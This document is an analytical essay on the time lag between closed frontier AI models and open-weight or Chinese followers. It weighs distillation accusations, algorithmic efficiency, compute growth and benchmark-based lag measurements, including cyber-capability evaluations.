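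To test whether a model could learn to reason without seeing another model's reasoning, DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had released before o1. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. This is good evidence that the method works without o1's outputs, at least on a small scale, but it can't show what DeepSeek used for R1.

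The accusations became much broader in 2026. Lawfare reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complained in February of coordinated campaigns by Chinese companies. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs in breach of its terms. A September report from Anthropic, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* summarises, attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude are:

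| Developer | February 2026 statement | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu AI | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

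The figures cover different periods, so they don't give a ranking. Most of the activity involved Anthropic's ordinary models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), only one distillation case involved its strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos.

The US government went further than the companies. In a joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accused six developers of taking billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the claims were groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that US companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard.

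The accused developers have replied less often. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July.

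Xian makes a good argument against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable. But Fable 5 already had a published test score in June, so Moonshot may have had a little longer to copy it. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, and Anthropic's count of 23 million exchanges covers the two months before K3's release.

OpenAI was more cautious about K3 at first. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity the company observed to the first week of July. That is probably too late to have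 contributed much to K3, though Moonshot could have used the data for later models.

There is little independent evidence. The exchange counts come from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. Several of the researchers Shen cites objected that US officials had offered no evidence about K3. But three companies and three agencies have reported similar activity, and other developers openly say that they train on models' outputs. Large-scale distillation therefore probably took place, but it is harder to determine how much the followers gained from it.

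### Whether to count distilled models

Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress because a distilled model's own training compute understates the resources that went into making it. Scher included them because developers trying to catch up will, in practice, use whatever models exist.

If Alibaba used the same 18 trillion tokens as for its 72-billion-parameter model, pre-training R1's 32-billion-parameter student took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and distillation added almost nothing. Pre-training the teacher took another 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so counting it nearly doubles the total. For a student a tenth of the size trained on the same amount of data, counting the teacher would raise the total about tenfold. Whether to count the teacher therefore matters most for small models, which set the records for reaching a score with the least compute.

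Which figure is right depends on the question:

- **How soon will a follower reach today's level?** Distilled models belong in the data, as long as the follower will have access to a teacher. The teacher's cost doesn't matter because the leader has already paid it.
- **How much have training methods improved?** Distilled models should be left out, or the teacher's compute added. Otherwise a leader's larger training run looks like a better algorithm.
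- **How much would it help to restrict access to closed models?** This needs both estimates, since the difference between them is roughly what followers stand to lose.

It is hard to find models trained without any output from other models. DeepSeek's web data contained AI-written answers, which the company says it did not collect deliberately, and leading developers also train on text from their own models. So an estimate that excludes models known to be distilled still includes some distillation.

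Byrnes proposes that distillation is also the main reason for the 3× yearly fall in the cost of using a model of a given quality. As developers build larger and better models, they can use them to teach smaller ones, which then reach levels that used to require a large model. This is plausible, but Byrnes doesn't measure how much of the fall comes from distillation. In much of this distillation, developers also turn their own models into "mini" versions, which doesn't help a rival catch up.

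### How much of the lag it explains

In May 2026 the policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that nobody had produced a good quantitative analysis of how much distillation contributes to catch-up. There still doesn't seem to be one. EconoTimes observed in late October that the new disclosures don't quantify that contribution either.

The nearest thing is a rough estimate that Epoch AI made in April 2026. It guessed that distillation lets followers get close to a leader's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Epoch AI based this on a few cases that are hard to compare:

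- The students of R1 needed several times less pre-training compute for their science scores, and orders of magnitude less for their mathematics scores.
- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so this is an upper bound.
- OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do considerably worse on some tests.

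The delay formula can convert distillation's compute savings into time. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 25 months to catch up if its own compute stays fixed and the compute required falls 3× a year (the rate for pre-training). If distillation also cuts the required compute threefold, the wait falls to 13 months, and a fivefold cut reduces it to 8 months. Distillation would then be equivalent to 12 to 18 months of improvement in methods. Adding the same saving to the 10× to 20× yearly rate that best fits catch-up progress would count distillation twice, because that rate already includes distilled models.

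Others who have trained models think the effect is smaller. Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that a cut-off would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. Distilled text mostly gives a model a first grasp of how to reason, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts. Without a teacher model, a developer could have its model try each problem many times and train it on the successful answers, though this takes more compute. It could also pay experts to write examples, as US companies do. Millidge suspects that Chinese developers distil mainly because it is cheaper and less trouble than hiring people.

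This is a strong argument about whether followers could manage without distillation, but it probably understates how much they gain from distillation now. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that other campaigns aimed to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. If Millidge is right that good practice environments and reliable grading are the real bottlenecks, a closed model can help with those too.

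Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens of example answers. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doubts that it is a crucial factor or that its effect on the lag would be easy to measure. Training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, so a follower has to find out which answers help.

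Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude to have a negligible effect on V4. The exchanges come to at most about 4 billion tokens, but that is as much as it took to distil R1 into Qwen, so the small number of exchanges doesn't prove that their effect was negligible. However, some of them were for grading, and V4 is a far larger model from a company that already knew how to train for reasoning. Distillation from Claude on the scale documented before V4's release is therefore a weak explanation of how DeepSeek matched GPT-5.

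MiniMax's behaviour suggests that followers find distillation valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on US models. It has an interest in that conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and uses distillation to explain why Chinese progress doesn't show that the controls have failed. Cloutier and colleagues give distillation a smaller role, saying that it helps followers identify and copy a leader's main advances faster.

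### How to tell the two explanations apart

Distillation and the spread of methods both predict a short lag, but they differ on what happens when leaders change their behaviour.

| Situation | If distillation dominates | If the spread of methods dominates |
|---|---|---|
| A leader keeps its best model private | Followers stall until they can use a comparable model | Followers continue, because papers, rumours and staff moves still reach them |
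| A leader sells the model but exposes less of its output | The lag grows, especially for reasoning and long tasks | The lag hardly changes |
| A follower draws level | It can't easily go further without a better teacher | It can pass the leader if it has better methods or enough compute |
| Researchers test followers on unfamiliar tasks | Scores are high where the teacher's answers were plentiful and lower elsewhere | Gains are more even |

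The prediction about passing the leader is weaker than it looks, because a student model can outperform its teacher if the developer selects the best answers, draws on several teachers or adds reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. Uneven scores are also ambiguous evidence of distillation, because tuning a model to popular tests produces them too.

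The best test is therefore a change in access, and one may already be under way. In October 2026, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation from Claude is the main cause of catch-up, open-weight models trained after this change should fall further behind Claude, especially in coding and software tool use, which the distillation campaigns targeted. If methods matter more, the lag should stay about the same.

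A stable lag would not settle whether distillation explains catch-up, because followers can still use data they collected earlier or turn to other companies' models. They may also need less data than Anthropic's percentages suggest. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, or 150 to 380 billion tokens by Lambert's assumption. A 99% cut would leave 15 to 38 billion tokens, which is still several times what it took to distil R1 into Qwen.

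## How long the lag is, and whether efficiency explains it

If the new safeguards against distillation slow followers down, the lag should grow over the coming months. That growth may be hard to detect, because estimates of the lag for 2026 already range from six weeks to eight months. Most of this variation comes from which tests researchers choose and what they count as a match.

### Lags on general tests

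Epoch AI measures the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2023. When it repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a capability gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

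For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest score and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is lenient because a model that is very probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

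The lag is probably closer to six months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a simpler rule. He takes the day an open-weight model's parameters became public and counts back to the first public closed model with an equal or higher score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which allows comparisons over several years. (The company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version.)

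| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the figures in the table are low points. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights about 100 days after K3's. Without other releases in between, the open-weight lag would have risen from 95 days to about 195 before dropping to 64. The real peak was probably lower, because rivals such as Xiaomi also released models that autumn. Epoch AI's daily average includes these increases, so it better reflects how far behind a user of open-weight models is on a typical day.

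Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, fitted trends to the data and found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It estimated that closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. When the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, the best open-weight model's is about 7 hours.

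The longest general lag comes from the US government's testers. CAISI put DeepSeek-V4-Pro eight months behind, although on the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included two that developers can't easily train for. It then fitted a model in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the AI model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

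p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96% to 97% on three public mathematics contests, almost level with GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The contests are so easy for current models that the scores can't reveal much of a lag.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, placed its June model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI found the model's overall capability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On PortBench, the model scored well below Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

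The measured lag can differ between two public indices, even for the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind on the Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

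### Lags in cybersecurity

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability, because that is how long defenders have before attackers can run a comparable model without safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July. Epoch AI's result is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a figure from Lyptus Research.

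| Tester | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Time horizon on hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Index of cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on long attacks than on short tasks, as we might expect, since small differences in reliability at each step compound over many steps. But AISI has only a few simulated networks for testing long attacks, and it treats that comparison as the weaker evidence.

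Kimi K3 shows how much the lag can depend on the field. In July it was close to the best closed models on the Intelligence Index. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. In another test, the best models gained the ability to run any code they chose in about 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did not do so in any.

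Its successor, K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, which puts the lag at about five months. Moonshot may have been able to release a model that was better at hacking, since Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

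Longer lags also appear outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Few developers are likely to have trained for this test.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier and colleagues think the spread of algorithmic efficiency lets open-weight models catch up quickly. They divide the history of language models into three eras, test each era's models on benchmarks from the time, and count how long an open-weight model took to match the era's first closed model. They conclude that this time halves with each era.

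| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17–20 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The first figure depends on whether the lag starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or with GPT-3.5 Turbo's release to software developers in March 2023.

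The trend depends heavily on which closed model is chosen to start each era. In the early era, DeepSeek-V3 came within a point and a half of GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release, so starting with GPT-4o would make that era's lag shorter than the next one's. Cloutier and colleagues start the third era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the paper's tests. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the lag falls from 8.5 months to 6, well short of a halving.

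Leaders also release models more often than they used to. Cloutier and colleagues give average intervals between releases of 213, 120 and 51 days for the three eras. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.4 to 2.8 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second, and 2.9 to 3.7 in the third. Followers now match a given model sooner, but by then the leaders have released at least as many newer models as before.

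Results on WeirdML, a test of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that require careful study of the data, suggest the opposite. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 and had still not matched o1-preview after eleven months. Cloutier and colleagues found that the updated R1 had matched o1-preview after eight and a half months. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that R1's developers had prepared it for well-known contests and not for odd problems. The WeirdML article warns that it extrapolates from very little data.

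Other data series don't show a clear trend in the lag. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and AISI thinks it has stayed about the same since. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. Because the gap varies so much, a change of a month or two is weak evidence of a trend.

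Extrapolation is even riskier. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models' time horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would take the lead in about eleven months. But if open-weight models gain by learning from the leader, they have less to learn as they get closer, so their faster pace may not last. The projection also depends heavily on the choice of scale. In the fitted trends in scaling01's article, Chinese models overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never do on the ECI.

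### Closed models that nobody outside can test

All these measurements count from a closed model's public release, but its developer has the model earlier. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected customers got the model on 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates as about equally capable, on 9 June. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5's level 175 days later. The lag is 238 days if counted from the limited release of Mythos Preview, and 280 days if counted from when Anthropic's staff first had access.

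A company choosing between models can buy only what is on sale, so the public release date is the right one for its purposes. Measuring how long a leader has a capability to itself requires the internal date, and by that measure most published lags are months too short.

A few smaller errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI did little to tune the ones it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Developers also sometimes offer a model through their own service before they release its weights. For example, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) covered that model's launch about eleven days before its weights were due.

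### How much efficiency a four-month lag requires

The delay formula can now be run backwards. A follower with 1/k of the leader's compute needs ln k / (ln g + ln h) years to catch up, where g is the yearly fall in required compute and h is the yearly growth in the follower's budget. If the lag is L months, then

g × h = k^(12/L)

For a tenfold compute gap and a four-month lag, this is 10³, or 1,000× a year.

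| Lag | g × h needed for a tenfold gap | g × h needed for a threefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000 | 81 |
| 4 months | 1,000 | 27 |
| 6 months | 100 | 9 |
| 8 months | 32 | 5 |

The estimates that best fit catch-up progress put g at 10 to 20. If the follower's budget grows 2.5× a year, the product is 25 to 50, far below the required 1,000. Even the highest published estimate of g, 60, gives only 150. Efficiency therefore can't explain a four-month lag by itself if the compute gap is really tenfold.

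The shortfall looks smaller when measured over four months instead of a year. Efficiency and budget growth together provide a factor of 25 to 50 a year, or 2.9 to 3.7 in four months. That closes about half of the tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale and leaves a factor of about 3 that something else has to explain. Over eight months there is no shortfall, because closing a tenfold gap in that time requires a yearly factor of 32, which is within the range of 25 to 50.

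### GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5

Epoch AI's table allows the same check with real models. GPT-5 has an ECI score of 150.0 and an estimated training compute of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with open weights 173 days after GPT-5 came out, with a score of 148.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the two scores count as equal, the required compute fell 11.4-fold in under six months:

11.4^(365/173) ≈ 170× a year

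Here the fall doesn't include budget growth, because the calculation is based on the compute Moonshot actually used. A rate of 170× is at least eight times the best estimates.

But K2.5 didn't quite reach GPT-5's score. Kimi K2.6 did, with 151.6, and came out 256 days after GPT-5. Epoch AI lists no training compute for K2.6, but if Moonshot used about as much as it did for K2.5, the rate drops to 32× a year.

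DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 in CAISI's tests. It came out 260 days later and used a seventh of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for that performance fell about 15× a year. All three comparisons use GPT-5 as the leader's model, with the same estimate of its compute. They differ in the follower's model and the standard for a match, and nearly all of the excess disappears under the stricter standards.

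The speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute is a serious weakness in all these comparisons. It could be off by a factor of 31 either way. If GPT-5 took a third of the estimated compute, the K2.5 comparison would give a yearly fall of 17-fold instead of 170-fold. Across the whole range, the yearly fall could be anything from none to over 200,000-fold.

Comparisons between large open-weight models are more reliable, because outsiders can check the number of parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025 with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A little over four months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 with 4.2 × 10²⁴. It used one-eighth less compute, whereas efficiency gains of 15× a year would have cut the requirement 2.6-fold. Neither company was trying to reach a fixed score with as little compute as possible, so the comparison understates the reduction that was achievable. It still suggests that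 followers don't get a large reduction every few months just by waiting.

### What fills the difference

Inflated scores probably account for the largest share. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was two months behind on the tests its developer chose and eight months behind on CAISI's, and the yearly efficiency gain needed to explain an eight-month lag is much smaller than for a two-month lag. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem with its own index, noting that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones.

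However, the estimates of 10× to 20× a year also come mostly from public benchmarks, so the same kind of training may have inflated them. The true g could be lower on private tests, and efficiency would then not fully explain even an eight-month lag.

Some leaders also made catching up easier by training inefficiently. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which scored 147.4. Sixteen days later, Alibaba released Qwen3-235B, which scored less than two points lower with about a hundredth of the compute. Sixteen days of algorithmic progress can't plausibly explain that difference. Inefficient training can't be the main explanation in GPT-5's case, because GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the estimated compute.

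Post-training matters more than the compute figures suggest. DeepSeek-V3 has an ECI score of 133.1 and used an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The updated R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released five months later, scored 142.2 at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of nine points with about a fifth more compute. More recently, Maier reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by keeping K3's base and mainly adding reinforcement learning, which the usual compute estimate leaves out.

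Leaders use post-training too, so it doesn't automatically favour followers. Post-training shortens the lag when a new technique gives large gains for little money and a follower can add it to a model it already has. Both conditions held for R1, but they will hold less well if leaders spend heavily on reinforcement learning, as Amodei expected them to.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation could supply the missing factor of 3 by itself. But the rates of 10× to 20× already include distilled models, so the 3× a year for pre-training is a better starting point. Together with a budget growing 2.5× a year, it closes a factor of only 2 in four months, which leaves a factor of 5 for post-training, distillation and everything else. With a six-month lag, the remaining factor is 3.7. Distillation could plausibly account for much of this remainder, but these figures can't separate its effect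 from that of ordinary post-training.

The tenfold compute gap may be wrong for the models that set the lag, because it describes company budgets better than final training runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a seventh of GPT-5's compute. If g × h = 27, a follower that needs to close only a threefold gap could do so in four months. Ample compute also doesn't guarantee a short lag. Amazon is one of the world's largest providers of computing, but on 3 December its model Ergo was still about three months further behind than Moonshot's model.

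### Why a constant lag can mean a wider gap

If the lag stays constant, the capability gap is proportional to how fast the leaders improve. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI gained about 8 ECI points in eight and a half months, or 12 a year, so a six-month lag means a gap of 6 points. The trend scaling01 fitted for Anthropic, which includes an estimated score for Mythos Preview, rises 25 points a year, so the same lag means a gap of 12.5 points.

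Raschka's scores suggest that something like this has been happening. Public closed models first reached Ergo's score of 323 in June and K3.1 Pro's score of 337 at the start of September. By 3 December, the best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. K3.1 Pro's lag was about half as long as Ergo's, but its gap in points was more than two-thirds as large (31 against 45), because most of the closed models' gains since June came in the last three months.

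When progress speeds up, the same lag in months also means a larger gap in time horizons. If closed models' time horizons doubled every 3 months instead of every 5.5, a 4.4-month lag would mean that they could do tasks 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can, up from 1.74 times. Even if the ratio stayed at 1.74, the difference in hours would grow as horizons lengthened. A closed model with a 12-hour horizon is about 5 hours ahead, and one with a 120-hour horizon would be about 51 hours ahead.

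When the frontier speeds up, the published lag is also a poor guide to how long followers will take to reach today's best model. scaling01 calls the published lag the backward-looking gap and the time to reach today's best model the forward-looking gap. In July, Kimi K3's backward-looking gap on the ECI was around five months, but on its current trend Moonshot would not reach Mythos Preview's level until late December, 8.6 months after that model's limited release. Moonshot seems to have slightly beaten that forecast. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out, about seven months after Mythos Preview, it passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index. This is only a rough check because it compares two different indices.

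### When the lag shrinks, holds or grows

If the leader's training compute grows by a factor H each year and the follower's by h, the delay formula implies that the lag changes each year by

ln(H / h) / (ln g + ln h) years

Recent models give some idea of H and h.

OpenAI's training compute rose from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 to an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, or about 1.6× a year. DeepSeek's rose about 2.2× a year between V3 and V4-Pro. Moonshot's grew faster, roughly 3- to 7-fold in the year between Kimi K2 and K3. K2 took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot hasn't said how many tokens it used to train K3, but with 104 billion active parameters, K3 would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP on as many tokens as K2, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ on as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

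Leaders' runs may now grow faster than they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI planned to triple its computing budget in 2026, and chips give about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. If final runs grow in proportion, H is about 4. With g = 15, the formula gives:

| Leader's growth (H) | Follower's growth (h) | Change in the lag each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6×, as from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.2×, as at DeepSeek | about 1 month shorter |
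| 4×, in line with OpenAI's budget | 2.2×, as at DeepSeek | about 2 months longer |
| 4× | 4× | no change |
| 4× | 7×, the high estimate for Moonshot | about 1½ months shorter |

These changes are small for such different rates of investment, because fast catch-up progress makes the lag insensitive to the compute gap. In the second row, the gap nearly doubles in a year, but the follower falls only two months further behind. If g were 3, it would fall nearly four months further behind.

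The first row may help explain why the lag hasn't grown much so far. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that the gap in training compute had grown only modestly, and guessed that the gap in total compute had barely changed. It expects Chinese developers to struggle to keep pace over the next two or three years, because US companies are building huge data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may already be widening.

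Moonshot would find it hard to repeat a 7-fold annual increase in training compute. If it trained K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used, another 7-fold increase would require about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or twice GPT-5's estimated compute. Smuggled chips, rented overseas computing or better Chinese chips could make that possible, but Epoch AI considers all three uncertain.

The formula also assumes that followers keep the same access to leaders' methods and outputs. If leaders limit distillation or keep more of their research private, g falls for followers and the lag grows even if the compute gap stays constant. A breakthrough that followers can copy with few resources, as happened with reasoning in R1, would shorten the lag for a while.

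The lag also depends on which companies publish their weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered, while Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. If the strongest followers stop publishing, open-weight models will fall further behind even if those companies keep pace with the leaders. If a leader published the weights of a recent model, the lag could almost disappear in a day, even if no methods had spread.
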